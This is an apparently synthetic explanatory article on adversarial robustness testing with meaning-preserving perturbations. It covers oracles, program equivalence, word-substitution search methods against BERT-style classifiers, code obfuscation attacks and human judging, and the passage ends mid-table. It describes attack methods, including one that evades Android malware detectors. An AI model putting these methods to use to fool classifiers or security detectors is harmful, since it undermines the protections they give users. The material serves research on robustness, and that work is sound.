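# Meaning-preserving perturbations of text, code and queries without a formal semantics

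## What makes a change to an input meaning-preserving?

A robustness test checks whether a machine-learning model's answer stays the same when its input changes in a way that shouldn't matter. The tester makes a deliberate change, called a perturbation, to an input that the model handles correctly. Researchers usually treat a change to an image as harmless if it moves the pixel values by less than a small numerical distance. Sentences, programs and database queries have no comparable measure, because changing one word or symbol can preserve the meaning or reverse it.

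Changing "film" to "films" in the film review line "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" doesn't change the advice. Yet *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows that this edit flips the prediction of a version of the language model BERT that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" in Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" is also a one-word edit, but it removes the compliment.

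A programmer can rewrite the test `a < b` as `b > a` without changing what the program does, but rewriting it as `b <= a` makes the test succeed exactly when the original fails. *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a collection of program pairs for testing whether language models can recognise equivalent code, gives both rewrites as examples. Similarly, the database query `SELECT name FROM staff WHERE age > 30` returns the same names if the condition becomes `30 < age`, but with `age >= 30` it also returns everyone aged exactly thirty. Counting changed characters would not separate the harmless edit from the harmful one in either case.

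### The target model and the oracle

Write f for the target model, the one under test, and f(x) for its answer to an input x. Write O for the oracle, meaning whatever the tester accepts as the authority on the correct answer: a human judge, a test run, a mathematical proof. A perturbed input x′ is a valid adversarial example if

- f(x) = O(x), so the model got the original right;
- O(x′) = O(x), so the perturbation left the correct answer unchanged;
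- f(x′) ≠ O(x′), so the model gets the perturbed version wrong.

A tester can get f(x) and f(x′) by running the model, and O(x) usually comes with the test data. O(x′) is missing because the search has just created x′ and nobody has labelled it.

Many early definitions left out O(x′), the oracle's label for the perturbed input. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, tabulated seven earlier studies and summarised the usual definition of an adversarial example as an x′ that gets a different answer from x and differs from x by less than some threshold ε. Suppose the perturbation changes "good" to "bad" in a one-line review, and the model rightly changes its verdict from positive to negative. Under this definition, the model has been fooled. Wang and colleagues add the requirement O(x′) = O(x), and define the oracle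 as the decision process that generates the true labels for a task. They also measure distance by the features the oracle uses, so if a person ignores background pixels when deciding whether a handwritten digit is a 0, changes to those pixels do not add to the distance.

The older recipe works only if inputs close to each other almost always share a label, an assumption its users rarely stated. The assumption is reasonable for tiny pixel changes to photographs but is of little use for testing text. Wang and colleagues observe that when a classifier represents a text by its word counts, no other text lies within a small enough distance of it. The assumption then holds only because every edit is excluded. A threshold loose enough to allow a one-word change allows "winter's" as well as "films".

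Their formal definition does not require f(x) to be correct, so a model that got the original wrong and the perturbed version right would satisfy it. Requiring f(x) = O(x) fixes this.

Wang and colleagues also use the framework to explain why adversarial examples exist. Under some continuity conditions, they prove that a classifier relying on even one feature the oracle does not use cannot be robust in their sense, however accurate it is. An attacker can alter that extra feature until the classifier's answer changes, while leaving every feature the oracle uses unchanged. In one of their examples, a spam e-mail contains added words in a font too small for a person to see, but a spam filter still processes them.

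A classifier can be useful even when an oracle is available to give the right output, as the case of malicious PDF files shows. In a 2016 study, Xu, Qi and Evans ran each altered PDF in a sandbox, a virtual machine that records what the file does, such as its network calls, and compared the record with that of the original file. This settles whether the file is still malicious, but it is slow and takes a lot of computation, so a fast classifier is still useful. Most language tasks have no test this decisive. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) contrasts malware detection, where the oracle's output is available, with tasks where the right output is unavailable or ambiguous and researchers rely on assumptions about distance instead. It also cites a survey by Jia and Liang in which people, acting as the oracle, sometimes changed their answers when the text was perturbed.

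An oracle may also be unable to label an input, for example when a perturbed sentence is gibberish or a perturbed program doesn't compile. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give the oracle an extra output, ⊥, for inputs that nobody can label. Since ⊥ differs from O(x), such an input is never a valid adversarial example, whatever the model does. In Ma and Ying's *Achieving Adversarial Robustness Requires An Active Teacher* (2020), the oracle is a "teacher" that may answer "uncertain", and a robust model has to agree with the teacher only where the teacher is certain. They conclude that robustness is always relative to a particular teacher. Two testers with different oracles can therefore disagree about the same perturbation without either being wrong, so a robustness figure means little unless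 the tester names the oracle.

### When the label changes and the model's answer does not

A classifier that gives the same answer to every input never yields a valid adversarial example, but it is useless, as Wang and colleagues point out. Its flaw is the opposite of oversensitivity. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines this flaw in terms of invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the correct answer changes (O(x′) ≠ O(x)) but the model's answer stays the same (f(x′) = f(x)).

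Tramèr and colleagues narrowed the definition. They require that the model classify the original input correctly, that O(x′) be a real label and not ⊥, and that the change stay within a size limit. Without the size limit the attack is trivial, because any input of another class that the model already mistakes for x's class would qualify. In their example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but overly invariant models still classify it as a 3.

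*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) applies the same pair of definitions to text. It calls a model's failure "fickle" if the answer changes when it should not, and "obstinate" if the answer stays the same when it should change. One target model, which decides whether two questions are duplicates, correctly matched "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" with a reworded version. After the researchers replaced "difference" with "sameness" in one of the questions, the model still classified them as duplicates, and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%. A search only for valid adversarial examples would not find this kind of failure, and training a model to ignore small changes can make such failures worse.

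If a distance always placed inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels, a tester could set a threshold on it and do without the oracle. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With the distance and one labelled example of each class, a classifier could give every new input the label of its nearest example and always agree with the oracle.

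If a distance doesn't perfectly separate perturbations that preserve the label from those that change it, no threshold avoids error. A tight threshold excludes label-preserving perturbations on which the model might fail, while a loose one admits perturbations that change the label, so a model that gives the same answer for all of them will get some wrong.

### What a formal semantics would supply

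A formal semantics is a mathematical definition of what every expression in a language means or does. Given one, whether two inputs mean the same thing has a definite answer, at least in principle. Two programs are usually considered equivalent if they produce identical outputs for every possible input. However, *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) notes that a test suite covers only finitely many inputs, so two programs that pass the same tests may still differ on other inputs.

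Even a cleverer procedure cannot solve this problem in every case, because program equivalence is undecidable. This means that no algorithm can take any two programs, always finish, and always say correctly whether they are equivalent. If such an algorithm existed, we could use it to find out whether any program A stops on any input i. We could write a program P that takes a number n and returns n², and a program Q that takes n, runs A on i, discards the result, and then returns n². P and Q are equivalent if A stops on i, but not if A runs forever, because then Q never returns anything. The algorithm would therefore determine whether A stops on i, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program and input.

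This result rules out a single procedure that decides every pair, but individual pairs can still be simple. For example, `a < b` and `b > a` plainly agree when a and b are integers. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (2025) likewise notes that equivalence is undecidable in general but can be settled for much real-life code.

Before anyone can prove two programs equivalent, someone has to decide which parts of their behaviour count, and Li and colleagues needed a separate answer for each kind of program in their collection:

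- For C programs, the contents of memory must match at corresponding points during the run.
- For programs that run on graphics processors, the outputs must match mathematically, ignoring rounding errors.
- For assembly code, only certain output registers matter.
- For solutions to programming contests, the outputs must match on every input that the problem description allows.

Adding a list of numbers in a different order can change the rounding, so a rewrite that reorders a sum may be equivalent under the graphics-processor rule but not under the rule for C.

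A tester often has only a fragment of a program, which makes it harder to tell whether an edit preserves meaning. In one C pair from *EquiBench*, the original sets `c = 1` only if two pointers, `p1` and `p2`, hold the same memory address, and the edited version replaces that condition with `true`. Declarations elsewhere in the program point `p1` and `p2` at different variables, so the assignment never runs in the original and always runs in the edited version. If the pointers had held the same address, the edit would have changed nothing, and a reader who saw only the `if` statement could not tell which case applied. Even the meaning of `a < b` can depend on code elsewhere, since some languages let programmers redefine comparison operators for their own data types. In a query, `age > 17` and `age >= 18` are equivalent only if the column holds whole numbers, which is recorded in the table's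 definition and not in the query.

For English, the theory itself is incomplete. In the 1970s, the logician Richard Montague used the tools of mathematical logic to give fully explicit accounts of fragments of English, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011) describes. On this approach, sentence A entails sentence B if B is true in every mathematical model of a situation in which A is true. A tester could count two sentences as equivalent when each entails the other, but only within the fragments covered. Those fragments were small, and semanticists now mostly study particular phenomena instead of building larger ones. No existing theory can determine whether an arbitrary film review and its perturbed copy have the same meaning.

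Even where the theory applies, equivalence can be hard to judge. "Groundhog" and "woodchuck" name the same species, but swapping them can change what a sentence means. John may believe that Phil is a groundhog without believing that Phil is a woodchuck, if he doesn't know that the words name the same animal. Montague's own account identifies the meaning of a sentence with the circumstances in which it is true, so it does not distinguish the two beliefs, and later theorists have had to refine it. Sentences can also be ambiguous or depend on context. "Every man loves a woman" can mean that all men love the same woman or that different men may love different women, and whether "I am happy" is true depends on who is speaking. Dictionaries are not much help either. Chen and colleagues point out that "competition" can replace "race" in some sentences but not in "the whole race of human kind".

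### Same meaning and same label

An adversarial example is valid, by definition, if it keeps the original label, meaning the correct answer for the task. Testers of text and code usually also require it to keep the original meaning, reasoning that inputs with the same meaning have the same correct answer. Morris and colleagues accept this as a general rule but give an exception. If the task is to classify passages as Modern or Early Modern English, replacing "why" with the older "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer. Code and queries have similar exceptions. Renaming a program's variables does not affect what the program does, but it may remove evidence of who wrote it. Two equivalent queries can take very different times to run, so their correct answers can differ if the task is to predict running time.

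A change is meaning-preserving if the meaning stays the same according to the oracle, and label-preserving if the correct answer for the task stays the same. A change can preserve the label without preserving the meaning. Chen and colleagues give an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The sentence "we should have some outdoor activities" follows from "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun". Changing "great" to "bad" changes the meaning of the second sentence, but the first still follows from it because the speaker still says "we should go out and have fun".

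A paraphrase can also keep most of the meaning but lose the part that the label depends on. In an example from *NLP Verification* (2024), the task is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a human or a machine. The language model Vicuna rephrased the input "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" This keeps the idea of enjoying conversation but drops the question about being human, so the original label is no longer correct.

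The field's vocabulary blurs the distinction between preserving meaning and preserving the label. Jacobsen and colleagues call a perturbation "semantic" if it changes the oracle's label and "nuisance" if it does not. By this definition, replacing "why" with "wherefore" is a semantic change when the task is to date the English and a nuisance change when the task is to judge sentiment, although it preserves the sentence's meaning in both cases.

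For most tasks, requiring a change to preserve meaning is more cautious than requiring it to preserve the label. This rules out some usable tests, such as the one about the weather, but testers can reuse a single judgement about meaning across many tasks instead of judging the label separately for each. When the label depends on style, authorship or running time, a judgement about meaning is not enough, and testers have to judge the label directly.

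## Why is the search harder for text and code than for images?

Before an oracle can judge a perturbation, the tester has to find one that alters the target model's answer. For images, a good search method exists, called projected gradient descent. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov et al., 2017) argued for this method, and it is still one of the default tests for image classifiers, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett et al., 2025).

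### Projected gradient descent on an image

Let x be the original image, y its correct label, and L the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer moves away from y. For every pixel, the gradient of L (written ∇L) gives the direction of change that would raise the loss. The search starts at x₀ = x, and each round has two parts:

- Step: x* = xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))
- Clip: xₜ₊₁ is x* with every pixel pulled back to within ε of its value in x

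Because the step uses only the gradient's sign, each pixel moves up or down by the same amount, α. In one of Doldo and colleagues' experiments, α was 1/255 and ε was 4/255, so on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a pixel could move one level per round and at most four levels from its starting value. If a pixel that started at 120 reached 125, the clip would put it back to 124.

Against an undefended image classifier, this search needed a median of three rounds to produce a wrong answer. Three rounds move a pixel by at most three levels, so for about half the images the search ended before clipping changed anything. Models trained to resist such attacks are harder to fool, and some images take thousands of rounds.

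Proving that no perturbation of an image within ε changes a model's answer is computationally intractable in general, as Doldo and colleagues note, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust. In practice, though, searching for image perturbations gives consistent results. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would find much better perturbations.

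Restoring the constraint also takes little computation, since clipping needs only a comparison for each pixel and no judgement about what the image shows. But the distance is a proxy for meaning. Mądry and colleagues chose it to capture whether two images look alike, and left fuller notions of similarity to future research. Changing 20 pixels turns the handwritten 3 into a 5, so a size limit can let through a change of label.

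### What happens to a gradient step on a word

A language model represents each word as a vector, often of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. The loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers, so a tester can compute a step for the word "charming" just as for a pixel. But the step almost always produces a vector that doesn't correspond to any word, so it can't be used in a sentence.

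Rounding to the nearest word gives a sentence again, but doesn't guarantee that it keeps the original meaning. A small step leaves "charming" unchanged, while a large one may turn it into an antonym, because words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors. For this reason, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, used vectors adjusted to separate synonyms from antonyms better than ordinary ones do.

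A tester can list acceptable substitutes and use the gradient to estimate the effect of each. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) analysed this approach in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*. It treats the model as if its output changed linearly, so the estimated effect of a substitution is the gradient multiplied by the difference between the two word vectors. These effects add up, so the tester can score each substitution separately and take the best few.

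The gradient estimate is often poor, because synonyms can lie far apart and a neural network's output is roughly linear only over short distances. In tests by Lei and colleagues, the gradient was useful for choosing which words to change but poor for choosing their replacements. They compared three methods on the same substitutes, allowing each to change up to 20% of the words. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the gradient estimate succeeded on 9.1% of inputs, while running the model on each candidate succeeded on 45.0%. Their own method, which used the gradient only to pick the words to change and then ran the model to choose the replacements, succeeded on 55.9%.

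### From a feature vector back to a program

Software classifiers often add another obstacle. A malware detector may first convert a program z into a list of features φ(z), such as which system functions it calls. An attacker can use gradients to find a feature vector that the detector would classify as harmless, but then needs a real program with those features. There may be no such program, and even if there is, the attacker still has to work out how to write it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this as the inverse feature-mapping problem.

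For software, the feature mapping φ is typically neither invertible nor differentiable, so the attacker can't run it backwards or follow a gradient through it. The features also don't change independently. An attacker who adds a function call that is common in harmless programs may have to add other calls to make the code work, and these change the feature vector too. These by-products, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features, can push the detector's score in the wrong direction, so the attacker has to search among actual programs and measure what each edit does.

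Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that anyone designing such an attack should state:

- **Available transformations:** which edits the attacker can make automatically. For example, an attacker may be able to add code but not remove it.
- **Preserved semantics:** which aspects of the program's behaviour must stay the same. Because equivalence is undecidable in general, they define it relative to a set of tests that both versions must satisfy.
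- **Plausibility:** whether the result would look genuine to a person inspecting it, which is hard to check automatically.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** whether the edit survives steps that involve no machine learning, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Image testers usually rely on the ε limit to ensure both preserved meaning and plausibility. An edit to a program can satisfy one constraint and fail another. For example, an earlier attack on Android malware detectors only added entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. The new entries left the app's behaviour intact, but a preprocessing step that looks for unused permissions could undo the attack.

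The constraints make the search harder, but it can still succeed. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that transplants working code into malicious apps. In tests using a dataset of 170,000 Android apps, it evaded both a leading detector and its hardened version, and took a few minutes on average to produce each app.

### How many candidates are there?

Suppose a sentence has W words and each has T acceptable substitutes. Each word can be kept or replaced with one of its T substitutes, so there are (T + 1)^W − 1 perturbed sentences, excluding the original. A twenty-word sentence with ten substitutes per word has 11²⁰ − 1, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰, perturbed versions. A computer that ran the target model a thousand times a second would need about 21 billion years to try them all.

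Limiting the number of edits helps, but the count still grows quickly:

| Words changed | Calculation | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 20 × 10 | 200 |
| Exactly two | 190 × 10² | 19,000 |
| Exactly three | 1,140 × 10³ | 1,140,000 |

The same computer would get through the three-word changes in 19 minutes. A human judge who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 3,000 hours, so the tester has to choose a few candidates for the judge to check.

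The search is easier for images than for text because the gradient improves all the pixels at once, and every point it reaches is close to a usable image. This is true even though an image has far more possible perturbations. A typical image has about 150,000 pixel values, and if each can change by at most four levels in either direction, it has up to nine possible settings.

Lei and colleagues prove that finding the best set of discrete replacements is NP-hard, even for some mathematically simple classifiers. No known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Their proof shows that an efficient method would also solve the subset-sum problem, which is to find numbers in a list that add up to a given total. Practical searches therefore look for a good perturbation rather than the best one.

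### Greedy, beam and population search

One cheap method is greedy search with word-importance ranking. Take this twenty-word review: "The plot is thin and the jokes are old, but the two leads are charming and the ending is lovely." Suppose the target model correctly classifies it as positive, with a probability of 0.90. With ten substitutes per word, and with probabilities made up for illustration, the search might go as follows:

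1. Run the model on the original review. This takes 1 query.
2. Delete each word in turn and run the model on what remains, which takes 20 queries. Deleting "charming" lowers the probability of "positive" the most, followed by "lovely" and then "ending".
3. Try ten substitutes for "charming" and keep the most damaging one, "disarming", which lowers the probability to 0.74. This takes 10 queries.
4. Leave "disarming" in place and try ten substitutes for "lovely". The best is "pretty", at 0.58, after another 10 queries.
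5. Try ten substitutes for "ending". "Finish" lowers the probability to 0.47, so the model now answers "negative". This takes 10 more queries.

The total is 51 queries. If no substitution had changed the answer, the search would have stopped after 221, having tried every substitute for every word once.

The search picks whichever substitute most reduces the probability of the original label. As Yoo and colleagues note, scoring substitutes this way assumes that the original label is still correct. "Charmless" would probably lower the probability more than "disarming", so it would score higher. Only the list of substitutes and any other constraints exclude it.

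Plain greedy search skips the ranking and tries every substitute for every unchanged word in each round. Three rounds on the same review would take 571 queries (200 + 190 + 180, plus one for the original). Beam search keeps several of the best sentences after each round instead of one, because a weaker first edit may lead to a better combination. If it keeps eight, three rounds take up to 3,161 queries.

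Population searches change many versions of a text in parallel. The genetic algorithm that Yoo and colleagues tested keeps 60 versions for up to 20 rounds. In each round it replaces a random word in each version with the best substitute, then mixes pairs of versions, favouring those with higher scores. Particle swarm optimisation also mixes each version with its own best form so far and with the best text found so far in the whole population.

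The extra queries produce some extra successes. Beam search and particle swarm optimisation had the highest success rates, but the swarm used on average 6.3 times as many queries (excluding one extreme case) as beam search with a beam of eight sentences, for a success rate only 1.2% higher. The genetic algorithm did better than that beam search in only one of 15 comparisons, and used more queries in 11. Yoo and colleagues recommend importance ranking for long texts because the number of queries it needs grows in proportion to the number of words, while for greedy and beam search it grows with the square of the number of words.

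### When does greedy search come with a guarantee?

Greedy search can miss words that have little effect alone but a large effect together. Lei and colleagues identified a condition that limits the damage. Let f(S) be the highest output the model gives to a chosen wrong label when the tester may replace any of the words in a set S. Adding a word to S never lowers f, since the tester can leave that word as it was. The function f is submodular if, whenever a set X is contained in a larger set Y and e is a word outside Y,

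f(X ∪ {e}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {e}) − f(Y).

If f is submodular, permission to change one more word helps less when the tester can already change many others. A greedy choice of m words then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. If the best three-word change would give the wrong label a score of 0.90, greedy search will reach at least about 0.57. If the best is 0.75, the guarantee is only 0.47, which may not be enough to change the answer of a two-label classifier.

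Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified kinds of neural network. One is a convolutional network, which examines a text through short windows of neighbouring words. The proof requires that

- the network has no dropout (random switching-off of units) and no softmax, the final layer that turns scores into probabilities;
- the windows don't overlap;
- the weights in the final layer are not negative;
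- every replacement under consideration raises the output of every filter, the units that scan the windows.

The other is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and carries information forward in hidden units. The proof covers only networks with a single hidden unit, positive weights, and an activation function that never decreases and is concave, meaning its slope never gets steeper. The recurrent network in the experiments had 512 hidden units and a more complex design, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also concerns a search that reconsiders all the remaining words in every round, which importance ranking doesn't do.

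A counterexample in Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *HydraText*, shows that the condition can fail for BERT. The review is "I love this movie", and the attack tries to raise the probability of "negative". The two substitutions are "get" for "love" and "cinema" for "movie":

| Review | Probability of "negative", per million |
|---|---|
| I love this movie | 24.32 |
| I get this movie | 27.24 |
| I love this cinema | 26.64 |
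| I get this cinema | 31.41 |

The word "get" adds 2.92 per million on its own and 4.77 after "cinema", so its effect grows, whereas under submodularity it would shrink or stay the same. The relative increase is also larger, at 18% after "cinema" against 12% on its own, so the softmax layer alone doesn't seem to explain the growth.

This example disproves submodularity for BERT in general, but it is weak evidence that greedy search performs badly, because all four probabilities are close to zero and the model's answer never changes. It also shows that a search may allow substitutions that change the meaning, since "I get this movie" is not a paraphrase of "I love this movie".

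In *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, the same group (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2021) developed a search that can undo earlier substitutions. Each step can add a substitution, remove one, or exchange one for another, and the search stops when no single move improves the score. They prove a bound on how far the result can fall short of the best. The bound holds even when f is not submodular, but it gets weaker as f departs from submodularity. Plain greedy search, which can only add substitutions, had consistently lower success rates in their experiments.

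### Choosing where and how to change a program

Gradients can still help if every discrete choice on offer is already acceptable. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations*, attacked a model that reads the body of a function and predicts its name. They allowed edits that shouldn't affect what the function computes, such as renaming a variable or inserting a line that prints an arbitrary word. One of their examples is this short function:

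```
def foo():
    b = 0
    r = b + 5
```

The example program can be edited at five sites: the two variables, and three positions where a print statement can be inserted. Renaming `b` to `world` and inserting `print("set")` makes the model predict the name "delete" instead of "foo".

The attack has to decide which sites to change and which word to put at each. Srikant and colleagues represent the first decision by a variable zᵢ for each position in the program, equal to 1 if the attack changes it and 0 otherwise, with a limit of k sites. A second variable, uᵢ, selects one replacement from the vocabulary. If Pᵢ is the original token, the perturbed program has

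P′ᵢ = (1 − zᵢ) · Pᵢ + zᵢ · uᵢ

at position i. This gives the original token when zᵢ = 0 and the replacement when zᵢ = 1.

Continuous relaxation then lets the variables take any value between 0 and 1. A site may now be 60% selected, and its replacement may be half `world` and half `set`. No real program looks like this, but the model can still process the mixture as numbers, so the loss has a gradient. Projected gradient descent applies again, with a projection that keeps the variables between 0 and 1 and within the limit on sites. At the end, the method treats the values as probabilities and draws a definite set of sites and words.

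This works better than rounding an arbitrary word vector because the allowed edits are meant to preserve behaviour in any combination, although a faulty transformation can still break the program. The final draw may weaken the attack, but it shouldn't change what the program does.

Optimising the sites and the replacements in turn, rather than together, helped. Averaging the loss over ten random points near the current one also helped, because the loss was jagged and its gradients were unreliable. The table gives the results on 2,800 Python functions that the model had originally named correctly. The success rate here is based on how many words in the predicted names the attack made wrong, not on the share of inputs.

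| Attack | One site | Five sites |
|---|---|---|
| Random sites, random replacements | 0% | 0% |
| Random sites, optimised replacements | 19.9% | 37.5% |
| Both optimised in turn | 23.2% | 43.5% |
| Both optimised in turn, with smoothing | 30.3% | 51.7% |

The first row shows that a model that withstands random behaviour-preserving edits in testing may still fail on edits chosen by a search. Choosing the sites well added only three to six percentage points, and smoothing the loss added seven to eight more. Much of the improvement therefore came from making the loss easier to search.

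### Better search or looser rules?

One search can succeed more often than another without being better, because success also depends on the search space. The tester defines this space by choosing which substitutes to allow and which checks each candidate must pass. Looser rules allow more candidates, so even a poor search is more likely to find one that changes the model's answer.

Yoo and colleagues found that new attacks often changed both the search method and the search space, which made it impossible to tell which change had helped. TextFooler, a widely used greedy attack, reported an improvement over an earlier genetic algorithm, but the two used different filters for the perturbed text. In a more severe case, a paper claimed that its sampling method beat the same genetic algorithm, but the sampling method had no constraint to preserve meaning.

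To separate the two effects, Yoo and colleagues ran each search method in the same three search spaces of substitute words. The first contained words with similar vectors, the second contained synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, and the third contained words that share basic units of meaning in the HowNet database. Each cell below gives the attack success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack for BERT on Yelp reviews.

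| Search method | Similar vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Importance ranking by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| Plain greedy | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Beam search, eight sentences | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
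| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

In the first space, replacing importance ranking with particle swarm optimisation raises the success rate by 13.5 percentage points but takes about a hundred times as many queries. Keeping importance ranking and switching to the HowNet space raises the success rate by 58.2 points and takes about twice as many queries. Even changing the words in random order in the HowNet space succeeds far more often than the best search in the first space.

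At least some of that gain probably comes from substitutes that don't preserve meaning. *HydraText*, by Liu and colleagues, includes an example in which an attack using HowNet-style substitutes changed "a terrific date movie" to "a heavy date movie". The attack counted as a success because BERT changed its answer. To compare two search methods fairly, a tester has to give both the same substitutes, checks and query budget.

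### How small edits add up

Projected gradient descent compares every new image with the original, so no pixel can change by more than ε in total, even after a thousand rounds. A text search has a similar limit only if it also compares each new version with the original. If it compares each version with the previous one instead, a series of small edits can take the text far from the original.

Yoo and colleagues required the vectors of a word and its substitute to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so this limit allows an angle of about 26 degrees. A search that replaced the same word repeatedly, and checked each replacement only against the last, could still drift far from the original word. If three replacements each turned the vector by 26 degrees in the same direction, the total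 would be about 78 degrees and the similarity to the original only 0.22. After a fourth, the similarity would be negative. For example, "excellent" might become "good", then "decent", then "mediocre".

Yoo and colleagues prevented such chains by letting each search change a word at most once. They also found that, in the original versions of the genetic algorithm and the particle swarm, the steps that mixed two texts could change the wording further without checking whether the result still met the constraints, so they added that check.

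Small differences can build up across a sentence even when each word is changed only once. For example, replacing "showed" with "indicated", "most" with "many" and "fully" with "substantially" turns "The trial showed that most patients recover fully" into "The trial indicated that many patients recover substantially." A check that looks at one pair of words at a time might accept all three edits because the words in each pair are close in meaning, but each edit weakens the claim. The tester therefore has to compare the whole finished sentence with the original. Methods that rewrite entire sentences, such as SECA's search over paraphrases, need the same comparison.

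When a search checks only that each text is similar in meaning to the previous one, small differences can add up, so the final text can differ in meaning from the original even if every edit passed. Exact equivalence prevents this because if program A behaves exactly like B, and B exactly like C, then A behaves exactly like C, however many edits separate them.

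## How can human judges stand in for a formal semantics?

Nobody has a usable definition of exact equivalence for everyday English, so testers ask people whether a perturbed text still means the same thing and use their answers as the test oracle. The result depends on which question the tester asks, whether the judges see the original text, how many judges there are, and what score counts as a pass.

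Much of the evidence about these choices comes from studies done between 2019 and 2023 of attacks that swapped single words to fool classifiers such as BERT. Studies from 2025 and 2026 use paraphrases written by language models, but their judges answer similar questions.

### Similar, or the same in meaning?

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced the greedy attack TextFooler and had two native English speakers judge 200 of the sentences it altered, 100 from film reviews and 100 from SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. The judges rated each altered sentence as similar to the original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average scores were 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for SNLI.

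Morris and colleagues asked judges to rate their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They objected to asking about similarity because people may call two sentences similar when they share most of their words but mean different things. In one of their examples, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". They proposed requiring an average of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28, and GeneticAttack, the earlier genetic algorithm, averaged 2.70.

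Only the film-review sentences appear in both studies of TextFooler. TextFooler scored 0.91 on them with the first panel and 3.37 out of 5 with the second, or 0.59 when the 1–5 scale is rescaled to 0–1. The wording of the questions probably explains part of this gap, but the studies also differed in their target models and judges. Jin and colleagues drew their sample from attacks on an older recurrent network, while Morris and colleagues attacked BERT, which takes slightly more changed words to fool. One study used two screened volunteers, and the other used ten paid crowd workers per pair. To measure the effect of wording alone, the same judges would have to answer both questions about the same pairs.

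A tester can also ask judges to classify the text. The volunteers in the TextFooler study classified a shuffled mix of original and altered sentences, and their labels for the two versions matched for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the SNLI items. A text can pass this test even if an edit reverses a key word. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a review that calls a film one of the "dullest" the writer has seen. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". Judges scored the original 1.9 for sentiment and the altered version 1.0, the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest of the review was hostile or because they took "neatest" as sarcasm.

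For other tasks, a small change in wording can change the label even when the general sense stays the same. Jin and colleagues give an inference example with the premise that a kid with a red hat is running. "A kid is running" follows from this, but "a girl is running" doesn't, although a judge might well call the two sentences similar. Testers should therefore ask judges about meaning if they want to claim that it was preserved, and ask for the label if they only need the correct answer to stay the same.

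### With or without the original

Judges who see both versions side by side can spot small changes, and Morris and colleagues made this easier by highlighting the characters that differed. But showing both versions is risky when judges are asked about the label, because they may carry the original's label over to the altered version.

Mozes and colleagues asked 43 crowd workers to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing words in film reviews while preserving the meaning and grammar. Separate judges then rated the sentiment of each text on its own. Only 58% of the workers' successful perturbations kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% of TextFooler's. The workers may have misjudged their own edits or relaxed the rules to fool the classifier. In either case, someone other than the person who made a change should judge whether it preserves meaning.

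*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) used both layouts in a larger study, with 378 people judging the output of nine word-swapping attacks on sentiment classifiers. Each participant labelled five altered and five unaltered texts as positive or negative, one at a time. Later, they compared four other altered texts with their originals and said whether the meaning had survived, answering "no" (1), "somehow" (2), "almost" (3) or "yes" (4).

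Participants gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones, which served as a control. About 28% of the altered texts got a different label, but people also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points.

| Attack | Given the original label | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 |
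| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 |
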